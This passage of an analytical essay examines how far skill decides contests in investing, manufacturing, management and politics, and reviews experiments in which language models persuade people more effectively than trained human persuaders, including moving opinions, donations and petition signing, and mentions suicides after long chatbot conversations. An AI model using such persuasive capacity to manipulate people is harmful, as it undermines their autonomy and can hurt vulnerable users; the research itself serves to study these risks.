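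If the model is roughly right, researchers should measure skill in dollars. In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015), Berk and Jules van Binsbergen multiplied each fund's return above its benchmark, before fees, by the fund's size. By this measure, the average fund gained about $3.2 million a year, and differences between funds lasted as long as ten years, which is much more persistence than percentage returns show. The dollar measure also has a weakness, since a lucky year at a huge fund counts for more than a brilliant year at a small one.

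### What an edge can win

The better manager in the table would do well to turn investors away. With $5 billion, the fund gains $50 million a year. With $3 billion it would beat the market by 3% and gain $90 million. With $6 billion it would gain nothing. In general, if the edge starts at a and falls by b for each dollar invested, the largest possible gain is

a² / 4b.

Doubling the edge quadruples the gain, so skill remains valuable, but beyond a certain size more money makes things worse.

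Renaissance seems to have understood this. It closed Medallion to outsiders in 1993, and from 2010 to 2018 it kept the fund at about $10 billion, apparently by paying out the profits. If it could have reinvested $10 billion at 63% a year, it would have had more than $30 trillion within 17 years, roughly the total value of American shares in 2018.

In the gambler's ruin, a player with a small edge eventually wins every chip because the weaker player has to keep betting at the same odds. In a market, the better trader's purchases correct the price and use up the opportunity, and the losers can switch to an index fund. A market can therefore have a very long skill chain without its best player taking everything, because the size of the other players' mistakes limits the prize. The prize can still be large. A $10 billion fund makes almost $7 billion a year at its average return before fees, which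 would pay for a serious attempt to win some other contest.

### AI traders

Trading is a harder test for AI than a forecasting tournament, because copying the market price can score well in a tournament but makes no money in trading. Good Judgment quotes the Financial Times's conclusion, from its test on interest-rate decisions, that the AI system could not yet identify where the market was wrong. People sometimes can. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, market prices shifted to imply that interest rates would stop rising. Good Judgment says its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right.

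Live contests between models have been too short to show much. In fall 2025 the company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, in which six language models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money for about 17 days. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won, gaining about 22%, and four of the six lost money. A trader would need an information ratio of about 9, five times Medallion's, for its lead to reach two standard errors in 17 days.

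In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports what founders of AI forecasting companies told him about their own results. One said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The people behind FutureSearch said they were beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the overall market rose or fell. Alexander believes both claims, though he notes that the second could be luck.

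If every bet is at fair odds, no strategy could have given the first founder more than a 35/2,000,000 chance, or about one in 57,000, of turning $35 into $2 million. His result is less convincing than those odds suggest, because prediction markets have a great many customers and news reports leave out those who lost their $35. It would help to know how many bets he made, since thousands of small wins could hardly be luck, whereas a few huge ones could. To judge the 25%, we would need to know how long it took and how much the portfolio's value varied.

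These claims have some independent support. The bot from Preseen, the company that made the money on Kalshi, also beat every human in a recent Metaculus tournament about finance.

Even if the claims are true, they don't necessarily mean that AI judges each question better than the best people do. Alexander points out that a person may need hours to find a mispriced market and work out the odds, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets a week, so it could earn far more than an equally skilled person just by making more bets.

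The founder's success also had a capacity limit. Another seven months at the same rate would have given him more than $100 billion. When Alexander asked whether that would happen, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

### Contests without a common price

Market prices let beginners use the knowledge of experts. Someone who knows nothing about companies can buy an index fund, pay almost no fees and earn better returns than most professionals. This is like letting a chess novice always play the move that strong players vote for, with more votes for those who have won more games. Nearly everyone would then play well, and we could learn little from the results about who understood chess.

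The weak persistence of investment funds' performance is poor evidence that war and business are shallow games, because it depends partly on investors' ability to buy the market average. Generals and chief executives have no equivalent. They can hire advisers and copy what has worked elsewhere, but they still have to choose a plan and carry it out.

Medallion is also a poor guide to how much a small edge helps someone who makes few decisions. The fund made a fortune from an edge of 0.75 percentage points per decision because it could make millions of decisions. A chief executive with the same edge and four major decisions a year would need about 4,400 years for it to reach two standard errors. To win reliably, a strategist with so few decisions would need a far larger edge on each one.

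The limits on what an edge can win also differ between trading, business and war. A trader's profits come from pricing errors that disappear as the trader exploits them. A company with a better product can build a second factory and sell the same product in another country, until it runs out of customers or its rivals catch up. An army that captures a province can use its grain and recruits to attack the next one, though it has to leave soldiers behind to hold the first.

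## What do differences in productivity show?

A manufacturer can't buy the average factory's know-how as easily as an investor can match the market by buying an index fund. If running a business takes skill that many people lack, factories that make similar products should differ widely in how much they get out of their workers and machines. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reviewed a decade of research and found large, lasting differences in almost every industry economists had studied. Most companies could evidently do much better, but it is harder to tell whether the best ones could, because there are no better companies to compare them with.

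### More from the same inputs

Economists usually compare businesses by total factor productivity, or TFP, which is output divided by a weighted combination of all the inputs. In a common version,

TFP = Y / (K^a × L^b × M^c),

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labor and M is materials. Each exponent is roughly the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%.

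Suppose two bakeries have identical ovens, and leave flour out of the calculation. If b is 0.7, a bakery with twice the staff should bake 2^0.7 = 1.62 times as much bread. If it does, the two bakeries have the same TFP, even though each worker in the larger one bakes 19% less. If it instead bakes twice as much as the smaller one, its TFP is 23% higher.

Anything that affects output but isn't in the formula counts as productivity, which is why Syverson calls TFP partly "a measure of our ignorance". TFP includes good management, but also better-trained workers, luck and mistakes in the accounts.

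Syverson found that in the average American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th from the same measured inputs. The economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found ratios of about 5 in China and India. Their method gives 3.3 for the United States, so the countries differ less than a comparison with Syverson's figure suggests.

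The American government now publishes similar statistics. The table uses figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How does productivity vary by establishment?* (2024), which compares plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles in 86 manufacturing industries.

| Ratio of the 75th-percentile plant to the 25th | 1987 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, average industry | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| TFP, average industry | 1.59 | 1.70 |
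| TFP, beverages | 2.05 | 1.80 |
| TFP, vehicle bodies and trailers | 1.46 | 1.31 |

If TFP follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a ratio of 1.70 between these percentiles means a ratio of about 2.7 between the 90th and 10th. Part of that gap comes from broad categories. "Beverages", for example, includes wine, whiskey, bottled water and ice, so the figures compare distilleries with ice makers.

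We can't work out from these ratios how many levels separate two companies. If one bakery always makes the same bread 2% more cheaply and customers care only about price, it will win every sale, so the 2% could amount to many levels. If customers go to whichever bakery is nearest, even a twofold advantage may amount to less than one level.

### Errors, prices and loans

Bad data can make plants look more different than they are, as Rotemberg and White (2017) note in discussing Hsieh and Klenow's work. Kim, Rotemberg and White show in *Manufacturing Dispersion* that even American plants misreport some figures, and that the measured spread between plants depends on how statisticians clean the data.

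Productivity differences persist, so one-off errors can explain only part of them. Syverson reports that a plant's TFP in one year predicts its TFP in the next with a coefficient of 0.6 to 0.8. Errors that don't recur can't contribute to this persistence, so they make up at most 20–40% of the variance. Removing 40% would reduce the American ratio only from 1.92 to about 1.66. Errors that recur every year are harder to rule out. For example, a plant with unusually able workers will look efficient for as long as they stay.

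Prices can mislead too, because most of the data record a plant's revenue instead of the number of items it makes. A brickworks with no competitor nearby can charge more and will look more productive. But more efficient plants tend to charge less, which hides part of their advantage. Suppose one brickworks makes 200 bricks and sells them for 90 cents each, while another uses the same inputs to make 100 and sells them for $1.20 each. The first is twice as efficient, but its revenue is only 1.5 times as high. Syverson notes that the gaps between plants are wider in studies with data on physical quantities.

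Market power helps explain how unproductive plants survive. Syverson (2004) gives the example of manufactured ice, which is much the same everywhere but costly to transport, so customers can't easily switch to a more efficient supplier far away.

Hsieh and Klenow emphasize another explanation, that capital and workers don't go where they would produce the most. In their model, a plant that earns more than its rivals from the same inputs should expand until the extra output lowers its price and the difference disappears. If it doesn't expand, something must be stopping it, such as a bank that lends mainly to state-owned companies. They estimated that if China and India allocated resources as well as the United States does, total factor productivity would rise by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India. Klenow (2022) says this misallocation may account for about half of China's manufacturing productivity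 gap with the United States, and a third of India's.

Klenow also notes that the most efficient plants earn the most from each unit of input, especially in poorer countries. According to the model, something is holding these plants back. A factory can therefore be far more efficient than its rivals and still not take their customers, because it can't borrow enough to grow.

Management explains part of the remaining differences in productivity. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 32,000 American plants and found that management practices account for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, roughly as much as research and development and twice as much as information technology. Some 40% of the variation in practices was between plants of the same company, so a company with a well-run head office can still have badly run plants. But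 a survey can't show whether good management makes plants productive or productive plants can afford better managers.

### Five months of consulting

In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues ran an experiment that gave free consulting to large textile companies near Mumbai. It covered 28 plants at 17 companies, all owned and run by families. The companies employed about 270 people each on average, which put them in the top 1% of Indian manufacturers by size. The researchers chose at random which companies would get the full treatment.

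A leading international consulting firm first spent a month at each of 20 plants, comparing the plant's methods with 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. These included routine maintenance of the looms, tracking stocks of yarn and daily meetings about defects. The problem was usually that plants didn't use the information they had. Of the plants that would get the full treatment, 93% recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29% checked the records daily, and none had a standard way to analyze them and act on the results.

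All 20 plants received recommendations. At 14 of them, owned by 11 companies, the consultants then stayed another four months to help carry out the recommendations. The other six plants were the control group.

| Share of the 38 practices in use | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with five months of consulting | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Plants with one month | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Total factor productivity rose by 17% in the first year relative to the control group. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, the full treatment cut defects by about a third and inventory by about a sixth. The researchers estimated that annual profits roughly doubled, rising by about $325,000 per plant. The consulting would have cost about $250,000 at commercial rates, so it would have paid for itself in about nine months.

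According to Bloom and colleagues, the companies had missed this opportunity mainly because they lacked information. Many directors doubted at first that the changes would help. Competition hadn't driven badly run companies out of business, apparently because better-run ones had too few managers with time to run more plants.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) report in *Do Management Interventions Last?* that all 17 companies agreed to take part again in 2017. The treated plants had dropped some of the new practices, often after a new plant manager arrived or when directors had less time. But they still used more of them than the control plants did, and more than the consultants and researchers had predicted. The treated companies also ran about 51% more looms per employee, relative to the control group. The researchers had no money to measure TFP again, but they inferred that output per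 worker was about 35% higher, based on the usual relationship between looms and output.

The practices spread within companies but hardly at all between them. By 2017 the treated companies' other plants, which the consultants had never advised, used as many of the practices as the treated plants. The researchers found no control company that said it had learned from a treated one. Rivals failed to copy a profitable advantage in eight years, which counts against the common argument that competition is shallow because rivals soon copy any advantage.

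The experiment had only 11 companies in one group and six in the other, so the exact percentages are uncertain. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 17% is only about a tenth of a fivefold gap, so most of the spread in India must have other causes or require larger changes. The consultants taught methods that foreign factories had used for decades. No treated plant kept improving by itself after they left, contrary to what some admirers of Toyota's management system would have predicted, and every one used fewer practices in 2017 than in 2011.

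### How long must a company excel?

Books about successful companies usually look for the methods that winners share. But some companies will have long runs of success by luck, and their methods may be no better than anyone else's.

Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, estimated how many companies to expect to succeed by luck alone. They ranked American companies each year from 1965 to 2008 by profitability and by Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. They modeled chance as a Markov chain, in which a company's odds of moving to another rank depend only on its present rank. Companies at the same rank have the same odds, so none is lastingly better than another.

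Suppose a company in the top tenth has a 70% chance of staying there for another year, whatever its history. Among 20,000 companies with ten years of data each, about 80 would stay in the top tenth for all ten years and look like champions.

The number of companies we would expect to do well repeatedly by chance also depends on the length of their records. *Lucky or Good?* (2010), a blog post about an earlier version of the research, reports that 45 of 865 companies with at least 11 years of data reached the top tenth five or more times. If every company had an independent one-in-ten chance each year, we would expect about two such companies with 11 years of data each, or 37 with 20 years each.

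Chance alone produces enough sustained winners to fool many observers, but Henderson and colleagues found more than their model of chance predicts. So some companies do have lasting advantages. The test may even be too strict, because the model's odds of staying on top for another year come from real companies and partly reflect skill. Subtracting the winners it predicts therefore removes some of the effect of skill along with the luck.

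But a lasting advantage need not come from good management, because early success can compound. Denrell, Fang and Zhao (2013), in *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance*, argue that how much a winning streak reveals about ability depends on how strongly success compounds. If one good year makes the next one likely, ten good years may be only slightly better evidence of ability than two.

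Lasting success is rare. Wiggins and Ruefli (2002), in *Sustained competitive advantage*, studied 6,772 companies over 25 years and found that only a very small minority did exceptionally well, and that this very rarely lasted. Raynor and Ahmed later identified 344 exceptional companies among more than 25,000. According to Consulting Magazine's *The Three Rules How Exceptional Companies Think* (2013), their team spent more than five years looking for a consistent pattern in what those companies did, and found one only after changing its approach. Their book offered general principles, such as competing on quality before price. Researchers who keep looking until they find a pattern will sometimes find one that is just coincidence.

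### Workers and stars

Individual workers provide cleaner evidence, because many people do the same job with the same tools. In *Individual Differences in Output Variability as a Function of Job Complexity* (1990), the psychologists John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch combined studies of workers' output. They adjusted for measurement error and for employers having already screened out some weak candidates. The standard deviation of output was 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in highly complex ones. If output follows a bell curve, the top 1% of workers produce about 1.5 times the average in simple jobs and 2.3 times the average in highly complex ones.

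This fits the idea that contests with more to think about leave more room for skill. But the trend covers only jobs where researchers could measure output, and nobody has a comparable measure for a general. The trend may not extend to chief executives and generals, whose jobs are more complex still.

Researchers dispute whether performance follows a bell curve. Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis argued in *The Best and the Rest* (2012) that it follows a power law, in which a few stars produce a large share of the total. They used data on 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that the choice of measures can produce such a pattern. If 1,000 actors compete for five award nominations a year, nearly all will have none, even if their talent follows a bell curve. Aguinis later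 co-wrote *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017), which compared more kinds of curve and found that most of the data fit one with fewer extreme stars than a pure power law.

Both sides could be right. Talent may vary moderately while rewards vary enormously, because voters, film studios and journals mostly pick whoever seems best. In that case, the size of a reward is a poor measure of how much better the winner is.

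### Chief executives and founders

A chief executive has no countable output, so researchers look at what happens when one leaves, falls ill or changes jobs. Fitza showed that the standard calculation credits chief executives for a good deal that is due to luck, and studying these events helps with that problem.

Illness is useful for studying a chief executive's effect because the company has the same chief executive before and after. In *Do CEOs Matter? Evidence from Hospitalization Events* (2020), Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon used Danish records of hospital stays and found that companies became less profitable when their chief executive was in the hospital, but not when other senior managers were. This is good evidence that chief executives do something useful, but it doesn't show that some are much better than others, because companies could do worse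 without their chief executives even if all chief executives were equally good.

A chief executive's sudden death allows a comparison with the successor. Timothy Quigley, Craig Crossland and Robert Campbell (2017) studied 240 sudden deaths of American chief executives between 1950 and 2009. Share prices rose or fell more after the later deaths, so investors had come to think it mattered more who was in charge. But investors may be wrong, and a price can also move because nobody knows who will take over.

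Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed managers who moved between large American companies in *Managing with Style* (2003). They found that a manager's approach to borrowing and investment tended to reappear at the next company, and that managers also made some difference to profitability. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce challenged this in 2013. They found no unusually large changes in company policy when a chief executive left for reasons unrelated to the company's results, such as death or ordinary retirement, but they did find large changes when the board had probably forced the chief executive out. Boards that want a new strategy may therefore hire someone who already favors it, in which case the change in policy comes from the board's choice.

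Founders who start a second company offer a test that depends less on inherited resources. Paul Gompers, Anna Kovner and colleagues studied venture-backed founders in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2010). About 30% of those who had already taken a company public did so again, while about 20% of first-time founders took their company public.

That difference is about half a level, but one earlier success is a noisy sign of skill, so the differences between founders could be much larger. Suppose half of all founders have a 6% chance of success each time and the other half have a 34% chance. First-time founders would succeed 20% of the time and previous winners 30% of the time, as in the data, although the weaker and stronger halves are about two levels apart. This assumes that one success doesn't make the next easier, which is doubtful. Gompers and colleagues found that successful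 founders were better at choosing the right industry and year, but they also suggest that a winning record makes suppliers and customers more willing to commit to the next company.

### The leaders' test scores

Barak and Edelman instead ask whether leaders are unusually intelligent. They use data from other researchers, who had matched Swedish men's scores on cognitive tests for military service to the men's later careers.

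| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Average yearly earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

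Barak and Edelman argue that if fast and accurate reasoning were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. Leaders' actual scores are much lower. Grace makes a similar argument, noting that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.

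The scores suggest that intelligence is only a modest part of what gets people to the top. If the heads of large companies are the one in a thousand people who best fit whatever companies look for, they would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in that fit. Their average test score, 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, would then imply a correlation of only 0.25 between the test and that fit.

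However, the people who get the job aren't necessarily those who would do it best. Owners may choose a son or a friend, and many clever people would rather be doctors. Chief executives of larger companies tend to score higher on intelligence tests, as we would expect if intelligence helped them do the job, but it may only help them get promoted.

Barak and Edelman anticipate this reply in a footnote. They argue that, given how much chief executives earn, companies would already have hired smarter ones if doing so were profitable. Their argument assumes that companies can recognize a better leader, which is difficult when feedback is scarce. The Indian textile companies overlooked changes that doubled their profits, even though those changes took only months to show results.

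Another reply is that people differ too little for comparisons between them to show much about a far greater intelligence. Comparing a runner who takes 10 seconds over 100 meters with one who takes 12 tells us little about the value of a motorcycle. Grace doubts that the human range is so narrow. She notes that in chess, about 2,000 Elo points separate the best human players from the worst, while the gap between amateur and random play may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800. The human range is therefore large compared with the gap between amateur and random play. This doesn't show how much room there is above the best human players, and chess engines have since reached several levels above them.

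### Catching up and going further

A productivity gap of 1.92 to 1 between good and bad factories shows that most factories could still improve by using known methods. But the best factories could already be as good as a factory can be. Teaching a weak plant to check its defect records is like teaching a chess beginner not to leave the queen undefended. The beginner improves a lot, but this doesn't show how much a grandmaster could improve.

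Catching up with the best existing practice could still change who wins. A company that ran every factory as well as today's best plants would have a large advantage over most of its rivals without discovering anything new. An AI that had only learned existing practice might gain the same advantage, if it could get the loans and the managers' cooperation that Indian companies lacked.

Growth at the frontier is better evidence of headroom, because it shows the best companies being overtaken. *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), an OECD paper by Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, defines the frontier as the most productive 5% of companies in each industry each year. Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by 2.8% a year at the frontier and by 0.6% elsewhere. Frontier manufacturers in 2013 therefore produced about 39% more per worker than those in 2001, while the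 rest produced about 7% more.

So the best companies of 2001 had not reached a permanent limit. But part of the growth in output per worker comes from buying more machines, and some may come from higher prices. The top 5% is also chosen again each year, so it always includes companies that were only lucky that year.

TFP growth, which corrects for the extra machines, was only 0.8% in American private business outside farming in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). At that rate, productivity would take about 80 years to grow by as much as the gap between the 10th-percentile plant and the 90th. The figure is an average for all companies, so growth at the frontier could be faster. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) describes signs of a revival in output per hour, but a few good quarters could reflect the business cycle or new equipment.

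Even steady growth at the frontier doesn't show that a cleverer manager could have done better at the time. The best factories of 2013 had software and machines that nobody could have bought in 2001. Grace makes the same point by comparing a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average person today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from what millions of other people learned in between. If frontier growth depends mostly on this shared knowledge, one brilliant company can speed it up only slightly, and its rivals will eventually benefit too.

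The best evidence therefore comes from factories that improve without new equipment. The economist Kenneth Arrow's *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962) describes one, the Horndal ironworks in Sweden. It made no major investments for 15 years, yet its output per hour of work rose by nearly 2% a year, or about a third in total. Its original managers had the same equipment but got far less out of it than was possible. Some of the gain may have come from people working harder, and nobody knows whether Horndal started near the frontier. Horndal also had daily feedback for 15 years, which a company choosing its next industry does not have.

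## How much does skill decide political contests?

Campaigns get an election result only once every few years, but they can test their methods on individual voters much more often. These tests are the best evidence on whether skilled persuasion wins votes, and since 2025 they have included direct comparisons between AI and people.

### Do campaigns change votes?

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In such experiments, a real campaign visits, phones or writes to randomly chosen voters, and researchers compare those voters' choices with everyone else's. The best estimate of the average effect on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. The best guess for television and online advertising was also zero, though there was less evidence.

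Campaign contact changed votes in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. In general elections, contact many months before election day often persuaded voters, but the effect faded before they voted. Close to the election, the same methods usually had no effect, even immediately afterward.

Some campaigns do better than the average of zero. The canvassing organization Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 race to find out which voters were responding, then concentrated on them. In one state, according to Kalla and Broockman, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition. At that rate, 100,000 conversations would gain an extra 5,600 votes, about half of Donald Trump's winning margin in Michigan that year. But the method finds persuadable voters only in some elections, and few campaigns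 can afford it.

Advertising shows a similar pattern. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. It used the testing company's complete archive, including advertisements that failed. Some advertisements worked better than others, but common theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which.

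Suppose the true effects of a campaign's advertisements have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and a test measures each effect with a standard error of the same size. Testing five advertisements and running the one with the best result would then gain about 0.4 points over picking one at random. That could decide a close race, but only if the campaign can afford to show the advertisement to most voters. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing mainly helps rich campaigns, so it adds to the advantage of having money as much as it rewards skill.

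### Two sides that cancel out

If two equally good campaigns each persuade 3% of voters, the result will look as if neither had campaigned. Small campaign effects could therefore come from two skilled sides canceling each other out.

The field experiments rule out the simplest version of cancellation, in which visits work and a rival's reply then undoes their effect. The rival doesn't know which voters are in the experiment, so it can't aim its reply at only the ones who got a visit. If visits worked, the visited voters would still differ from the rest after the rival replied.

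However, these experiments measure only what one more visit adds to what voters have already heard. By October, both sides may have made every argument that could move anyone. Another visit would then change no votes, even though a campaign that had stayed silent all year would have lost badly. To test this, researchers would have to vary one side's whole campaign at random across many districts while the other side carried on as usual. To measure skill, they would also have to give some districts a better team with the same budget. The field experiments did neither, and Kalla and Broockman say that their evidence doesn't cover a candidate's positions, personal qualities or overall message, which may be where most of the skill lies.

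### AI persuaders

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion so far, with nearly 77,000 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by an average of 8.3 points compared with a control group, while those told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. About 40% of GPT-4o's original effect remained a month later.

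Making a model larger helped slowly, adding about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but given different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Gaining that much from added computation alone would take about 160 times as much. A small open model improved from about 6 points to 9 when a second model picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Tailoring the arguments to the individual never added more than a point.

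Changing people's preferences between candidates was harder. Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support moved by two or three points on a 100-point scale and that about a third of the change remained a month later. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, about four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure, views shifted by more than ten points. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that people are easier to persuade when there is no party label to follow.

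*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI models with a real campaign advertisement in the same survey. The advertisement raised support for an immigration policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the AI models raised it by 20.3. But the advertisement lasted a minute at most, while the typical chatbot wrote about 600 words and could answer objections, so the survey compared a conversation with a video as much as it compared AI with people.

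### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison. People and AI models argued for the same positions in the same text chat, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best human persuaders. The debaters, who included four world champions, lost to the AI and then came back for eight hours of coaching. During the coaching, they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

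| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the various human groups. If an AI and a person each talked to one such participant, and we counted only the cases where exactly one of them succeeded, the AI would be 0.6 to 1.1 levels ahead.

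The human persuaders differed little in skill. Once luck was removed, the standard deviation within a group was only about 0.7 points, and the highest estimate for any individual was still four points below the AI's average. Persuasion therefore resembles Guess the Digit of Pi, in that humans perform about equally well but clearly better performance is possible. A researcher with only the human results might have concluded that people were already close to the limit, as Barak and Edelman suspected.

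The AI's lead over the coached debaters may have come from writing faster and at greater length, rather than from wiser arguments. It wrote an average of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead disappeared. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

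In a real campaign, volunteers could narrow the gap by pasting in prepared answers, which the experiment didn't allow. Speed is still an advantage when only one side has it, but a strategist who is cleverer but no faster may gain little in a contest that rewards the number of claims.

Most of the effect also wore off: at a follow-up five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for the human persuaders. A campaign would therefore want to hold its conversations shortly before the vote, when Kalla and Broockman found voters hardest to move. It would also have to get voters to talk about politics for 14 minutes without paying them, while a rival's AI tried to do the same.

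### Acting against one's own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The opinion experiments don't test this prediction, because someone can change their opinion of a housing policy without giving anything up.

In another experiment by Hackenburg and Wagner's team, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7, so the AI was clearly better at changing behavior. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up £20, because people often donate to charity willingly.

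*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, for whom signing was hardly a sacrifice. The study also found no correlation between how much a model and its instructions changed opinions and how much they changed behavior. Success at changing opinions is therefore a poor guide to whether AI could talk people into harming themselves.

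*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that events are already proving the prediction wrong, citing suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Those deaths are good reason to worry about chatbots' effects on vulnerable people, but they don't show that AI is better at manipulation than a trained person.

The narrow prediction therefore remains untested, but the argument behind it looks weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to be near the limit of how persuasive anything can be, and thought that human slowness rarely matters outside areas like chess. But in text conversations, the debaters seem to have lost because they were slow.

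### Does it matter who leads?

Persuasion helps decide who wins office, but skill could also matter once a leader is in power. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) studied 57 leaders' deaths from illness or accident since the Second World War, and found that economic growth changed more after them than chance would explain. A leader one standard deviation better than average added about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would make a country 16% richer after a decade than it would be under an average leader. The effect was strongest in autocracies, and there was no clear effect in democracies, where parliaments and courts limit what one person can do.

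*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compares successful and failed attempts to assassinate national leaders from 1875 to 2004. Whether an attempt succeeds is often close to random. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off beside the platform where he had been speaking. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. The effects on war were less clear and depended on how intense the fighting already was.

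Both studies are strong evidence that it matters who rules an autocracy, but leaders differ in their aims as well as their skill. A dictator who loots the treasury and one who builds railways may be equally good at staying in power, yet growth would change sharply if one replaced the other. Growth is also not a contest with a rival, so the results can't be converted into levels.

### Changing the question

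The political scientist William Riker thought the greatest political skill was changing the choice in front of voters. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), he described politicians who would have lost but won without changing anyone's mind. They added a new proposal, changed the order of the votes, or made people argue about a different issue.

Suppose a council of nine has three groups of three members and can afford only one project.

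| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tax cut | School | Road |
| B | School | Road | Tax cut |
| C | Road | Tax cut | School |

At first the council chooses only between the school and the road. Groups A and B both prefer the school, so it wins 6–3. The leader of group C then proposes a tax cut and arranges for the council to vote on it against the school first, with the winner to face the road. The tax cut beats the school 6–3 with the votes of A and C. The road then beats the tax cut 6–3 with the votes of B and C. Group C gets its first choice, although no member's preferences have changed.

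The trick fails if group A looks one vote ahead. Its members can see that the tax cut would lose to the road, which they like least, so they vote for the school in the first round and the school wins. But group C's leader can plan for this by putting the tax cut last.

| Order of votes | Result if members vote for what they prefer | Result if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| School against road, no tax cut | School | School |
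| Tax cut against school, winner against road | Road | School |
| School against road, winner against tax cut | Tax cut | Road |

In the last row, members of group B who look ahead see that the school would lose to the tax cut, so they vote for the road to avoid their worst outcome. A leader who doesn't know how far ahead the others think should choose this order, because group C then gets its first or second choice either way.

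This is the clearest political case of an open-ended move, and it rewards thinking further ahead than an opponent. But it works only if people's preferences happen to form a cycle like this one and the losing side has the power to add proposals and set the order of votes. Without that power, the losing side still loses 6–3, however skilled its members are.

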